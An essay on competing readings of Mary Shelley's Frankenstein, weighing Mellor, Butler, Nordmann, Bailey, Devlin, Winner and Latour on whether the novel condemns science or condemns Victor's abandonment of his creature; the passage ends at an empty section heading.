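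The science writer Philip Ball (2016) doubts that Shelley planned so carefully. He thinks she mixed her ingredients "unwittingly", and that her passion for Gothic storytelling helped to stop the book becoming "a self-consciously calculated affair". If he is right, Shelley probably did not intend the match Mellor finds with Darwin's ranking of reproduction. But Percy Shelley had been reading Darwin since 1811, and Mary Shelley could have absorbed the idea without planning to illustrate it.

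### Nature as a woman

Mellor then argues that scientists who wanted to master nature tended to picture it as a woman. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who campaigned for a new experimental science in the early 1600s, promised to deliver Nature to his reader and "make her your slave". Henry Oldenburg, a future secretary of the Royal Society, praised men who went from nature's antechamber "to her inner closet". In the novel, Victor's teacher Waldman tells his students that modern chemists "penetrate into the recesses of nature" and reveal what she does "in her hiding places". Victor later says he "pursued nature to her hiding places". The repeated phrase is Mellor's best evidence from the text, because it suggests Victor learned this way of thinking from Waldman.

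Victor also tries to produce a child without a woman. Mellor sees this as an attempt to steal the female role in reproduction and so make women unnecessary to the survival of the species. In *Usurping the Female* (1988), she connects this attempt with the nightmare he has just after the creature wakes, in which he kisses Elizabeth and finds himself holding his mother's corpse. Elizabeth dies on her wedding night, after Victor has sent her into the bedroom alone. Mellor thinks nature takes revenge on Victor. He falls ill whenever he works on a creature, and thunderstorms follow him from Geneva to Orkney.

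This part of the argument helps explain why Victor deserts the creature, since he has made a child with no mother and never planned to mother it himself. But Mellor adds that even a mother's care could not have saved the creature from rejection and misery. That claim favours the hubris reading over the abandonment reading, and she gives little argument for it.

Mellor's alternative is also open to the objection she makes against scientists who define nature as female. The view she attributes to Shelley, by way of the poet Wordsworth, is of nature as a "sacred all-creating mother", which is a kinder picture but still a female one. The storms are weak evidence for her reading too, because Gothic novels are full of them and the creature, who has stolen nothing from nature, has to sleep out in the same weather.

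### Waldman's lecture and Victor's warnings

Waldman's lecture matters because it offers Victor the grandeur he thought modern science lacked. Victor had despised modern science for its modesty, and complained that he had to exchange "chimeras of boundless grandeur for realities of little worth". Waldman grants that modern scientists "promise very little", but then says that they have "performed miracles" and gained "new and almost unlimited powers".

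However, Waldman's lecture does not separate Mellor's two kinds of science. The miracles he lists include the discoveries of how blood circulates and what air is made of, which are descriptions of nature. Afterwards, he sensibly advises Victor to study every branch of natural philosophy, including mathematics, and offers him the use of his machines. He never suggests creating life or working in secret.

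Bartlett, in *Frankenstein and Scientific Revelation*, points out that Waldman and his rude colleague Krempe believe in the same modern science and differ mainly in how they treat Victor's vanity. Krempe calls Victor's earlier reading nonsense, while Waldman tells him that the work of "men of genius, however erroneously directed", almost always benefits mankind in the end. Bartlett considers Waldman's remark the dangerous one. A student who believes it has little reason to ask whether his own work is misdirected. Shelley may well be criticising how scientists praise science, which Mellor also stresses, but that criticism does not extend to chemistry itself.

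Victor's warnings to Walton are more sweeping. In Shelley's 1818 text, he says before beginning his story that he hopes Walton's search for knowledge will not prove "a serpent to sting you". Later, when he refuses to reveal how he gave the creature life, he says that his example shows "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge" and that a man is happier if he believes his native town to be the world.

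Taken literally, that would condemn not only the science Mellor calls bad but also Darwin's study of fossils, Clerval's study of languages and most travel. The creature says something similar when it complains that its sorrow "only increased with knowledge", but it had been learning about history and human society, not chemistry. Two of the three narrators, then, say that knowledge can make a person miserable, which is different from saying that experiments are wrong. Victor is also explaining why he will not share a dangerous method, and keeping that method secret does not require everyone to stay at home.

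Victor's rule about the affections fits Mellor's argument much better. He says that a study that tends to weaken your affections and spoil your taste for simple pleasures is "certainly unlawful", by which he means unfit for the human mind. He has just described how he stopped writing to his family and failed to notice a beautiful summer.

Victor's examples come from history rather than the laboratory. If people had always followed the rule, he says, Greece would not have been enslaved, Caesar would have spared his country, and the empires of Mexico and Peru would have survived. America would still have been discovered, but "more gradually". The rule therefore covers conquest and exploration as well as science, and the test is what a pursuit does to the person pursuing it. Waldman passes this test, since he has spent his life on chemistry and is still kind. The rule also agrees with what the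 preface says about domestic affection, which is a reason to give it more weight than Victor's other warnings.

Mellor strengthens this point in the 1988 version of her essay with a line from Mary Shelley's manuscript. In the published text, Victor puts off his feelings of affection until he has finished "the great object" of his work. Mary Shelley originally wrote "the great object of my affection", and Percy Shelley cut the last three words. In her draft, then, Victor transfers his love from his family to the experiment, and he runs away from it once it can look back at him.

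Mellor compares Victor Frankenstein with Harvard physicists surveyed by Evelyn Fox Keller, a scholar of gender and science. They tended to be more comfortable with objects than with people and preferred to leave the social consequences of their work to others. The comparison may be a fair criticism of those physicists, but it is not evidence of what Shelley meant, and physicists at one university are a small sample of modern scientists.

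### From one kind of science to all of it

Mellor is inconsistent about how much science Shelley would allow. In one place she writes that experiments produce monsters when scientists lack respect for nature and a strong sense of responsibility for what they make. By that standard, Victor could have done his experiment well. But she ends the 1987 essay by recommending "detailed, loving, and noninterventionist description". Chemists who split compounds and doctors who treat fevers intervene in nature, so this would allow little beyond astronomy and natural history.

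Popular versions of the story often leave no room for good science. The critic Marilyn Butler summed up their message as "don't usurp God's prerogative", or "don't get too clever with technology". Peake's playbills had advertised much the same moral in 1823, so it did not come from simplifying Mellor. But it is roughly what remains of her argument without Erasmus Darwin, her example of good science. Mellor complains that the media have turned Victor into a caricature, the "mad scientist".

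Others extend the warning from technology to the Enlightenment as a whole. *David Ashford's A Book of Monsters*, a review of a recent study of horror, says that Ashford finds "anti-Enlightenment sentiment", or at least anxiety about the Enlightenment, where Romanticism and the Gothic meet. Ashford starts with Shelley because she was interested in people who try to exceed human limits. In a later guide to Shelley's work, Mellor writes that the novel "turns a skeptical eye on the Enlightenment celebration of science and technology". Being sceptical of that celebration doesn't have to mean rejecting science and technology, but readers could easily miss the difference.

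Mellor's original argument counts against the anti-Enlightenment reading. Erasmus Darwin was an Enlightenment thinker who explained the history of life by natural causes and wanted to make farming scientific. If Shelley took him as her model of a good scientist, she was not attacking reason itself. Even a short summary of Mellor's argument can keep this point. Crossref-it.info's study guide *Good and bad science*, which openly follows Mellor, calls the novel's argument about science "quite complex" and tells students that the book contains both good and bad science.

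### The Prometheus objection

Mellor describes Victor's experiment as a theft from nature and an offence against a sacred order, like Prometheus stealing fire from the gods. But Mary Shelley's circle admired Prometheus. Byron wrote a poem in his honour in July 1816, within weeks of proposing that the group write ghost stories, and Percy Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound* (1820) made him a hero who helps free humanity from a tyrant god. So the subtitle "The Modern Prometheus" might well have been a compliment to Victor.

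Victor's hopes give the objection some support. He wants to "pour a torrent of light into our dark world" and perhaps one day to bring back the dead. The Conversation's *Frankenstein at 200* calls his aims commendable and says it is wrong to read the novel as straightforwardly sceptical of scientific progress. Mellor quotes the line about light as evidence of a thirst for knowledge and power. Both readings are possible, because in the next sentence Victor looks forward to a new species that will bless him as its creator.

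Some of the people who wanted to control lightning also wanted to reform society, which does not fit well with a story about domination. Mellor also connects Adam Walker, who taught Percy Shelley, with bad science, but a Times Higher Education review of the essay collection *Frankenstein's Science* places him in a tradition of radical performers of electrical experiments.

Mellor answers the objection in *Promethean Politics* (1988). She agrees that Byron and Percy Shelley identified with Prometheus, and argues that Mary Shelley chose the subtitle to criticise them. This is plausible, because Mary Shelley had seen at first hand how their ideals could harm other people. Percy Shelley had left his first wife with one small child and another on the way. Byron had left England that spring, leaving behind his baby daughter, the future Ada Lovelace. Mellor links Victor's failure as a parent to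 irresponsible leaders who put their own interests first.

Her reply shows that the subtitle need not be praise, but not that it is an attack on science. If Shelley was thinking of her husband and Byron, she was criticising poets and fathers at least as much as chemists. Shelley may also have admired Prometheus and thought Victor fell short of him. In the ancient Greek play *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus accepts terrible punishment for helping human beings, whereas Victor flees from the one being he has made.

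### A more cautious Davy

Mellor's account of Davy is one-sided, although she includes some of the other side herself. In the same 1802 lecture, Davy criticised people who speculated about the chemistry of life. Instead of slowly lifting the veil over living nature, he said, they had "vainly and presumptuously attempted to tear it asunder". He also disowned "delusive dreams" of abolishing labour, disease and death. Mellor thinks that Shelley heeded these words when she created Victor. If so, Shelley learned part of her case against Victor from Davy, which makes him an odd choice to represent what she opposed.

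Fairclough describes Davy's position more fully in *Frankenstein and Chemistry*. Davy used electric current to break chemical compounds into their elements, and he took care to distinguish this from the work of people like Aldini. From 1812 he belonged to a society that aimed to show that chemistry could not explain life, because the causes of life were divine. He was not entirely consistent, though, since he had reported finding galvanic action in living matter in 1801 and stayed interested in the subject for the rest of his career.

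Fairclough also describes William Nicholson, a close friend of Godwin's who is harder for Mellor to explain. In 1800 Nicholson and the surgeon Anthony Carlisle used a newly invented battery to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Nicholson and his wife had offered to look after the children when Mary Wollstonecraft was dying. In an unpublished memoir of her father, Shelley praised Nicholson's "mingled theory & practice" and thought he would have prospered "in these days of mines, tunnels, railroad & steam engines". She does not sound like someone who wanted scientists only to describe the world. But she was writing long after *Frankenstein*, about a man her father had loved, so the memoir is limited evidence of what she thought at eighteen.

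The best defence of Mellor is that someone can be modest about explaining life and still boast about controlling nature. Davy did call the chemist a master, and his 1812 textbook praised chemistry for the discovery of gunpowder, which he said had made war "less personal, and less barbarous". An ambitious student could easily remember the boasts but not the cautions. Shelley would then have had good reason to worry about how Davy advertised chemistry, even if Davy's own research was nothing like Victor's.

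### Too much science, or too little literature?

In *Rereading Frankenstein*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Jin (2018) accuses Mellor of contradicting herself. Mellor blames Victor for failing to care for the creature, but also for making it at all. Jin argues that the experiment itself succeeds, since the creature is intelligent and, at first, kind. On this reading, the disaster happens because literature has fallen behind science. Victor's society can produce a new kind of person, but its books and schools have not taught people to sympathise with one.

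Jin uses fire as an example of a technology that is good or bad depending on its user. The creature finds a fire that some beggars have left, learns to keep it going, and uses it to stay warm and cook. After the De Laceys reject the creature, it burns down their cottage. The creature also learns sympathy from books, and it weeps over the death of Goethe's Werther, whose life is nothing like its own.

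The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. A man can be wrong to make something and also wrong to desert it, just as someone who causes an accident through recklessness still has to stop and help. But the two faults suggest different advice for the next inventor, either not to make the thing at all or not to abandon it once it is made. Jin is right that Mellor moves between the two faults without saying which matters more.

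The De Laceys are a problem for Jin's own explanation. They read aloud, play music and teach their foreign guest from a history book, yet Felix beats the creature with a stick. Jin generally answers that people in the novel have not properly understood what they read and need a better literary education. But if every cruel reader counts as proof that literature has not developed far enough, no character could be evidence against the theory. Mellor can reply that Victor's trouble came from the way he worked, not from a lack of books. As a boy he acted in plays that Clerval based on tales of chivalry, yet at Ingolstadt he still neglected to write to his father.

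## The case against reading the novel as anti-science

Mellor used Shelley's knowledge of chemistry to argue that the novel criticises scientists who want to master nature. In 1993 the critic Marilyn Butler looked instead at Shelley's knowledge of medicine and concluded that the 1818 text was close to some of the most radical science in London. Others have defended the book on different grounds. A philosopher thinks Victor was hardly a modern scientist, and two magazine writers who both favour new technology disagree about whether he was a monster.

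### The surgeons' quarrel

Butler's evidence is the public quarrel between two London surgeons, John Abernethy and William Lawrence, who both held professorships at the Royal College of Surgeons. Abernethy had been Lawrence's mentor, and according to Hektoen International (2025), both taught that particular functions and diseases belong to particular parts of the body. They disagreed about what makes a body alive. Abernethy was a vitalist, who believed that an immaterial principle pervades every living thing, while Lawrence was a materialist, who believed that life needs only suitably organised matter.

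Abernethy and Lawrence argued in lectures to medical students. According to an account in the *Monthly Repository*, a magazine of the time that the NCSE has put online, Abernethy set out his theory, Lawrence "controverted and ridiculed" it in 1816, and Abernethy defended it the following year. A review in American Scientist (2022) of the literary scholar Sharon Ruston's book on the novel quotes some of the ridicule. Lawrence complained that vitalists compared their principle to magnetism, electricity or galvanism, or said it was oxygen. "’Tis like a camel, or like a whale," he said, borrowing Hamlet's joke about the shape of a cloud. He thought they were imagining an invisible being, as people had always done when they could not find a cause.

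Ruston explains that Abernethy believed morality and religion were at stake. If humans and microscopic animals had the same kind of life, he could see nothing especially moral or divine about humans. Lawrence used the continuity between humans and other animals to argue against him. In a passage from his 1819 lectures that Plant Morphology quotes, Lawrence says that if human thought needs an immaterial principle as well as a brain, so does the thought of the cleverer animals, which differs from ours only in degree. The same reasoning applies to each simpler animal in turn, so anyone who grants the principle to humans must also grant it to the oyster.

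Lawrence was the Shelleys' friend and doctor, and they were discussing his subject when Mary Shelley began the novel. On 15 June 1816, near Geneva, Byron's physician John Polidori wrote in his diary that he and Percy Shelley had talked about "principles" and "whether man was to be thought merely an instrument". The Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Frankenstein Chronology* suggests that this may be the conversation about "the principle of life" that Mary later remembered as taking place between Percy and Byron.

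Butler, quoted by Fairclough, argues that the novel "acts out the debate between Abernethy and Lawrence" closely enough for informed readers to recognise it. This makes the book sympathetic to radical science. If Lawrence was right, life is not a divine gift, so making a living body may be difficult or foolish but is not a theft from God. Much of the 1818 text fits this view. Victor never tries to give the creature a soul, and its mind grows out of what it sees and hears. In its last speech it recalls the warmth, leaves and birds of its first summer and says "these were all to me".

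Butler called the original plot secular in the London Review of Books in 1988. She wrote that words such as "presumption" and "unhallowed" were added in the 1831 revision, under the influence of Shelley's conservative critics and adapters. According to *The Original ‘Frankenstein’* in the London Review of Books, Butler's later edition of the 1818 text traced how the revision retreats from controversial science. On this account, people who find the novel hostile to science have often been reading the 1831 version.

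Butler is right about the general direction of the changes, but the 1818 text is not as secular as she suggests. It already contains the creature's phrase "curious and unhallowed wretch" and Victor's comparison of himself to "the archangel who aspired to omnipotence". The reviewer in American Scientist goes further than Butler and finds "no hint in the novel of any God at all", although the creature calls Satan the "enemy of God and man".

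It is also unclear which surgeon Victor resembles. Ruston thinks he follows Abernethy's theory, because he first discovers the principle of life and then has to build a body to put it in. Victor's phrase about infusing "a spark of being" into a lifeless thing supports her. Her reviewer is unconvinced and sees only matter in the creature. Shelley never explains the spark, so the text allows both views. If Ruston is right, the novel could still favour Lawrence by having a vitalist's experiment end in disaster, but then Victor would be the one it mocks.

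The theory Shelley drew on was daring but not yet disgraced. Lawrence's serious trouble came in 1819, a year after the novel, when he published the lectures that discuss the oyster. According to a biographical entry, *Lawrence, Willam*, he withdrew the book within a month because he risked losing his hospital posts. In 1822 he tried to stop a pirated edition, but the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, ruled against him, apparently because Eldon thought the lectures denied Christian doctrine. The book went through ten more printings. The review in *American Scientist* also claims that the College barred Lawrence from practising medicine, but King's College London's *William Lawrence* lists him as a surgeon at St Bartholomew's Hospital from 1824 to 1865, and he later became the College's president. His troubles could have affected Shelley's 1831 revisions, but not the 1818 text.

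Butler's case is good evidence that Shelley followed a scientific dispute with interest and took the radical side seriously. It is weaker evidence of what she thought of Victor. A materialist can agree that life is only organised matter and still think that nobody should create a living being as Victor does. Butler did not admire him either. In 1988 she described him as secretive and antisocial, and the publisher's synopsis of her edition, on the bookseller Blackwell's website, calls the 1818 text a "mocking exposé of leaders and achievers who leave desolation in their wake".

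### An alchemist at a modern university

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argues that Victor's ambitions are older than modern science and do not belong to it. This argument does not depend on Shelley having heard of Lawrence. As a boy, Victor looks for the elixir of life and the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold. He also tries to raise ghosts and devils. He admits that a disciple of the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus may seem strange in the eighteenth century.

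Nordmann concludes that readers in 1818 would have found these hopes out of step with "this enlightened and scientific age". But in the novel Krempe, the rude professor, uses that phrase when he hears what Victor has been reading. One fictional scientist's opinion of alchemy is weak evidence about Shelley's readers. Others share Nordmann's general view. Prospect says that Victor "comes from an older tradition of alchemy and occult science", and the scholar James Rieger called his chemistry "souped-up alchemy".

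Victor's training at Ingolstadt mostly counts against Nordmann's claim, because although alchemy gives Victor his goal, he reaches it by methods that Krempe and Waldman taught him. His boyhood incantations never work, and he blames his own inexperience. At university he studies chemistry and anatomy, and within two years he has improved some chemical instruments and won the university's admiration. He then works out the cause of life by observing how bodies decay. He insists that the discovery did not open to him "like a magic scene" and that its stages were "distinct and probable". He can bear to work among corpses partly because his father brought him up without superstition, so he sees a churchyard only as a place where dead bodies are.

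According to *‘A disciple of Albertus Magnus [...] in the eighteenth century’*, one early French translator consistently changed Shelley's "chemistry" to *alchimie*, so that Waldman teaches "modern alchemy". The change makes Victor's education fit Nordmann's theory, but Shelley's Waldman says nearly the reverse, that the old teachers "promised impossibilities, and performed nothing".

The border between alchemy and science was not very clear in any case. Ball points out that making a homunculus, a tiny artificial man, was scientifically plausible in the sixteenth century, when the alchemist Paracelsus hoped to do it. Fairclough shows that chemists in Shelley's day still relied on ideas such as "affinity", which suggested a cause without identifying one. Their most advanced instrument was the battery, and they could not agree on how it worked. Its inventor, Alessandro Volta, had studied the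 torpedo, a fish that gives electric shocks, and wanted to call his device an "artificial electric organ". An ambitious student who suspected that chemistry, electricity and life were connected would have shared that suspicion with respectable scientists.

Nordmann partly accepts this. He says Waldman shows Victor how modern science can revive the alchemists' wishes, which leads to his main subject, the difference between science and what he calls technoscience. In his account, scientists try to describe the world and are modest because the human mind is limited, while technoscientists try to control how things work together, whether or not anyone fully understands them. His examples of technoscience include plastics, nanotechnology and computer simulations. People build the simulations from simple statements until the whole is too complicated for anyone to follow. He says such a machine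 "does the work of thinking for us", and counts it as another way of animating lifeless matter.

So Nordmann clears science of the charge by defining it narrowly, much as Mellor did when she recommended describing nature without intervening in it. On his definition, Victor's fault may well reflect on people who make new materials, crops or artificial intelligence, but not on those who study how blood circulates. Nordmann finds most of today's "monsters" more unsettling than terrible, but his argument does little to defend technology against the Frankenstein metaphor.

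### Bailey on bans and delays

Ronald Bailey, who wants to defend technology, argues in a 2018 essay for Reason that the cautionary reading comes from "a profound misunderstanding of the original text" of 1818. In his summary, the creature begins as a "peaceful vegetarian" and becomes violent because people stone and reject it. Bailey blames Victor, who made the creature and ran away, and his title calls Victor "the real monster".

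Bailey argues that opponents of new technology use this misreading to get it banned or restricted. In 1972 the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin wrote that "the Frankenstein myth is real", and warned about cloning and in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The first IVF baby was born six years later, and by 2017 there were nearly seven million. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether gene-splicing experiments at Harvard were "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". The city council halted the experiments for two three-month periods, then allowed them to go ahead. More than 450 biomedical companies now operate in and around the city. Bailey also cites a German estimate that opposition to golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India by 2014.

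These cases suggest that calling a biological technique a Frankenstein has been a poor predictor of harm, although Bailey chose the cases and they all turned out well. He also mentions a journalist who applied the name to nuclear missiles in 1945, and he does not call that fear silly. He does not show that the metaphor caused the delays. People opposed golden rice for many reasons, and some would surely have opposed it without Shelley's novel. None of this shows what the novel means, since campaigners could misuse a book they had understood.

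One of Bailey's examples supports the opposing view. In the 1970s, biologists paused their own gene-splicing work and met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Bailey regrets the delay this caused. But Victor never consulted another scientist about his plan, and readers who blame his secrecy could fairly say that he needed a meeting like Asilomar.

In the closing passage that the writer Colavito quotes, Bailey says there is "nothing immoral" in Victor's aspiration to "banish disease from the human frame". That is true, but Victor has this aspiration as a boy, while looking for the elixir of life, and in the same sentence he exclaims "what glory would attend the discovery". By the time he makes the creature, he hopes for a grateful new species and, eventually, the power to raise the dead. Shelley never shows what would have happened if he had tried to cure a disease.

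Colavito unfairly accuses Bailey of ignoring the creature's point of view, since Bailey describes its suffering at length. Colavito's better objection is that Victor knew, or should have known, that society would never accept such a being. If the creature's misery was foreseeable, Victor wronged it by making it, not only by abandoning it. Bailey could answer that a loving maker might have prevented most of the misery, or given the creature a less frightening face. But Bailey would then have to concede that this particular experiment should have waited, which is a kind of caution.

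### Devlin on achievement and murder

In *Achievement and Moral Cowardice* (*The Objective Standard*, Winter 2025), John Devlin attacks the idea in Bailey's title, that Victor is the real monster. He writes that calling Victor this "excuses violence and damns human achievement". He grants that Victor is cowardly and reckless and evades his responsibilities, but finds it "bizarre" to treat those failings as worse than the murder of a child. He also insists that, within the story, Victor's creation of conscious life is the greatest scientific breakthrough in history.

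Bailey and Devlin agree that making the creature was not Victor's sin, but they defend technology in different ways. Bailey blames Victor to clear the science, while Devlin fears that readers who despise Victor will end up despising ambition too. Both describe the murder of William to suit their case. Bailey says the creature chokes the boy "in an effort to silence him", which makes the killing sound nearly accidental, while Devlin stresses vengeance. In the novel, the creature tells William "you shall be my first victim", and a moment later grips his throat to silence him.

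Devlin compares the creature with Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014 and left a manifesto about women who had rejected him. Devlin's main evidence is a quotation that ends with the creature saying "Not I, but she, shall suffer". His cuts make the passage sound as if it is about one woman, but the creature has been looking at a portrait of Victor's dead mother and then threatens Justine. Shelley added the threat in 1831. In the 1818 text the creature thinks only that Justine is one of those "whose smiles are bestowed on all but me", then plants the portrait on her. Both editions contain the resentment Devlin describes, but it is less sexual in the first.

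The comparison also leaves out that people stoned, beat and shot the creature, which is worse than spurning its affection. But Devlin is right that explaining a murder does not excuse it. Walton makes the same point over Victor's body, when he compares the creature to someone who throws a torch into a pile of buildings and then sits among the ruins to "lament the fall". The creature does not claim to be innocent. It tells Walton that his abhorrence "cannot equal that with which I regard myself", and asks only why it should be "the only criminal".

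Devlin's picture of Victor as "a devoted son, fiancé, and friend" is harder to accept. Victor neglects his family for nearly two years while he works, and lets Justine hang without telling the judges what he knows. Devlin is more convincing when he says that Victor's fault was failing to pursue his ambition rationally. The reviewer in American Scientist similarly complains that a sensible young chemist would have started with a rat, and could have become famous for that.

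### Victor's last words and Walton's return

Shortly before he dies, Victor tells Walton to "avoid ambition", even "the apparently innocent one of distinguishing yourself in science and discoveries". He then asks himself why he is saying this, and adds, "I have myself been blasted in these hopes, yet another may succeed." Readers who disagree about whether the book is a warning can each quote only the part that supports their view. Shelley kept both parts in 1831, though she strengthened the hubris reading elsewhere.

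Both sentences are narrower than either side would like. In the first, Victor warns Walton against wanting to distinguish himself, not against wanting knowledge. In the second, "these hopes" are hopes of distinction in science generally. Victor does not say that someone else should make another creature, and a few minutes earlier he called his own experiment "a fit of enthusiastic madness". Some readers will see an honest man correcting an exaggeration, while others will see a man ruined by ambition who still cannot give it up, so that even the retraction can serve as a warning. Prospect finds him "more a tragic hero than a wicked meddler" in these scenes, which is compatible with either reading.

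The creature acts as though someone else might indeed succeed. It plans to burn its own body so that nothing is left to copy. This is the clearest attempt in the book to suppress knowledge, and it comes from the only character who knows what it is like to be the result of that knowledge.

Walton's return is just as open to dispute. The Common Reader's *Frankenstein and the Scientific Self* contrasts Victor with Walton, who "tempered his ambition with empathy", and reads their linked fates as a warning against "unfettered intellectual desire". On this reading, Victor dies after ignoring other people, while Walton listens to his crew and goes home.

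Readers who deny that the book is against exploration can argue that Walton gives way to his crew but keeps his ambition. His ship is stuck in the ice and many of his men are already dead when the sailors ask him to promise that he will turn south if a passage opens. He writes to his sister that he would rather die than "return shamefully". When he gives in, he blames "cowardice and indecision", complains of injustice and says he is coming back "ignorant and disappointed". He never mentions Victor's story as a reason. Victor's dying advice cannot be the reason either, because Walton has already agreed to turn back by then, and Victor had earlier urged the sailors to press on.

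Walton does give one reason that supports The Common Reader. "I cannot lead them unwillingly to danger," he tells Victor. He still thinks the voyage was worth making, but he accepts that other people may refuse to risk their lives for it. Victor never gave his family or his neighbours in Geneva that choice, because he told none of them about the creature. The lesson would then be about consent, and it would apply to both polar voyages and laboratories without condemning either.

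The reviewer in *American Scientist* thinks the comparison between Walton and Victor is foolish, because sailing north is nothing like creating a conscious being. The reviewer blames the 1831 edition for making the comparison explicit. In that edition, Victor tells Walton that he is "pursuing the same course". But the comparison was already in the 1818 edition, where Victor tells him, "You seek for knowledge and wisdom, as I once did".

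### Defending inquiry without defending Victor

A critic can show that Shelley did not condemn inquiry as such by pointing to one example in the book that she treats as acceptable, such as Waldman's chemistry. Butler's evidence about Lawrence makes it still less likely that she wanted people to stop asking what life is. But a critic who claims that she endorsed Victor's project needs evidence that he was right to make the creature, given what he knew and how he went about it, and that evidence is much weaker.

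Devlin comes closest to the stronger claim, but even he concedes that the novel, in keeping with its time, warns against unbridled ambition and "playing god". He asks people to read it "through a pro-human lens" instead. Readers could follow this advice about which values to bring to the story without believing that Shelley held those values.

Victor's second experiment is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the book favours going ahead with risky experiments. In Orkney he could have finished the female creature, but for once he thought about the risk to other people, and he stopped. Reason describes this as betraying his promise, which it was, but Victor still maintains on his deathbed that he "did right in refusing". If Shelley agreed with him, she thought a scientist should sometimes leave an experiment unfinished, and she could have believed that without opposing science.

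## Winner and Latour: the fault lies in deserting what one has made

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, and Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, each turned the abandonment reading into a general account of technology. Both thought that Victor's great fault was running away from the creature and that modern societies treat their inventions the same way. But Winner concluded that people need to get better at refusing technologies, while Latour concluded that they should keep inventing and look after the results.

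### Winner on unfinished creations

Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) asks why people so often feel that technology is out of control, and whether the feeling makes sense. In the last chapter, "Frankenstein's Problem", Winner expected critics to call his argument Frankensteinian, and replied by asking whether they meant the book or the film. In the typical film, as he summarises it, the monster goes wrong because an assistant stole a criminal's brain by mistake. The novel's monster has no such defective part, and Winner took the novel to be about "things that have been created but not in a context of sufficient care".

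In Winner's account, Victor makes something powerful, provides no place for it among people, and then tries to forget it. Because the creature has needs that nobody planned for, it comes back with demands, and Victor experiences it as an outside force. By the time he accepts responsibility, he can no longer repair the damage. Winner thought whole societies do this. People adopt a machine or a system for one narrow use, and it rearranges how they live and work. They come to depend on it without understanding it, and then they are not free to change it, so it seems to run by itself.

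Winner thought this happened because the whole point of an invention is to have something without having to think about it again, not because inventors were unusually careless. He called technology a "license to forget". People want to use electricity, for example, without learning about the network that supplies it. He also compared new technologies to laws, because they settle how people will live, but almost nobody debates them as they would a law. He likened this to the American founders sleeping through the constitutional convention of 1787.

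In the previous chapter, Winner argued that large organisations give everyone in them an excuse, since no one person sees or controls the whole. One of his examples came from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who had written that a programmer might set up an evolving system without understanding its limits, and so would not deserve full credit or responsibility for what it did. Winner asked what would then "stop an incomprehensible program from developing a lethal edge". Victor is a poor model for this problem because he knows that he made the creature, whereas thousands of people who each worked on part of a system could honestly say that they did not make it.

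Winner doubted that he could offer any remedy equal to the problem. He suggested that the people a technology will affect should help to plan it, that non-experts should be able to understand it, and that it should be easy to change. His oddest suggestion was "epistemological Luddism", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines. Groups of people would agree to disconnect a technology for a while, without destroying it, then study what they missed and why they had come to need it.

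He read the plot less carefully. He wrote that the creature caused a boy's death unintentionally, although in the novel it tells the boy, William, that he will be its first victim. He also thought the creature first becomes monstrous less because of its looks than because of Victor's terror at his own success. But nearly everyone else who sees the creature is terrified too, although they had no part in making it.

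### Latour on loving monsters

Latour's version is better known, partly because of its title, *Love Your Monsters* (2012). The essay grew out of his favourable review of *Break Through* (2007), a book by the American environmental writers Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger. Latour (2008) had already discussed the book at length in *« It’s development, stupid ! » or How to Modernize Modernization?*. In a speech, Latour (2015) recalled that the two writers had extracted the essay from his review and chosen the title. The essay gave its name to a collection that CUSP's *A Progressive Anthropocene?* dates to 2011, and Nordhaus and Shellenberger's think tank, the Breakthrough Institute, posted the essay online in 2012.

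Latour wrote that people who use "frankenfoods" as a term of abuse for genetically modified crops have forgotten that Frankenstein was the man who made the creature, and have also forgotten "Frankenstein's real sin". In Latour's view, Victor's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it.

The essay was aimed at environmentalists who want people to withdraw from nature because of pollution and climate change. Latour thought they were repeating the mistake that had caused the damage. Every new technology ties people to more things, from soil bacteria to the climate, but modern people had believed that technology would free them from nature, so its consequences shocked them. If technology does create more ties, unexpected consequences are normal, and the right response is to keep dealing with them. He pointed out that a French national park contains villages,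 post offices and subsidised cows, and takes constant work to keep "natural enough" for tourists.

Latour applied the same idea to the precautionary principle, a rule in European law for acting when scientists are still uncertain about a risk. He supported the principle and thought it meant that those who start something must follow its consequences "all the way". Many people on both sides of the debate took it to mean that nobody should do anything until someone had proved it harmless.

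Latour's model of a good maker was the Christian God, who stood by human beings when they sinned and sent his son to save them. Shelley's creature makes part of this comparison. After reading *Paradise Lost*, it tells Victor that Adam was happy and "guarded by the especial care of his Creator", while it was wretched and alone. But Adam disobeys God despite this care, so a caring maker can promise to stand by his creation but not that it will behave.

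By 2015 Latour was unhappy with how his publishers had used the argument. They now called themselves ecomodernists and hoped that better technology would let people prosper while taking less from nature. He told them he felt "a deep antipathy" to the idea and compared it to an electronic cigarette, which lets an addict carry on as before. He was not sure they had understood his essay. In the same speech he said that at the end of the novel Victor screams in repentance that he will never again be an apprentice sorcerer, "or something to that effect". Latour's argument depends on Victor confessing to the wrong sin, but in Shelley's novel Victor dies without finding his own conduct blameable.

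### Where they part

Winner and Latour disagree most clearly about dependence. Winner wanted people to think worse of technologies the more dependence they create. Latour thought that technology has always brought growing attachment between people and things, and that it is a mistake to expect anything else. He wrote that the goal must not be "to stop innovating". Winner thought that the decision to use something at all usually matters far more than how people use it, and he wanted them to recover the ability to say no. In his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*, he said that any worthwhile philosophy of technology must ask how to limit it.

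Latour's comparison of technologies to children obscures this disagreement, because an engineer can decide not to build a design, while a parent who regrets having a child still has to bring it up. Victor has the engineer's choice twice, when he hesitates before making the creature and again in Orkney. *Love Your Monsters* discusses neither occasion.

One of Latour's examples brings him closer to Winner. In the 1980s hundreds of French patients received blood contaminated with HIV while officials waited for experts to agree about the danger. Looking after the consequences would have meant stopping the transfusions at once. Caring for a technology can therefore include stopping its use, which the essay's title does not suggest.

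The comparison between the creature and ordinary technology is also imperfect, because the creature can be lonely and so Victor wrongs the creature itself. A pesticide or a power station has no feelings, so a duty to care for one is really a duty to the people and animals it affects. Berkeley made the same shift from the creation to those it affects in 1949, when he applied the creature's demand for fair treatment to the profits of automation.

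### Did misery make him a fiend?

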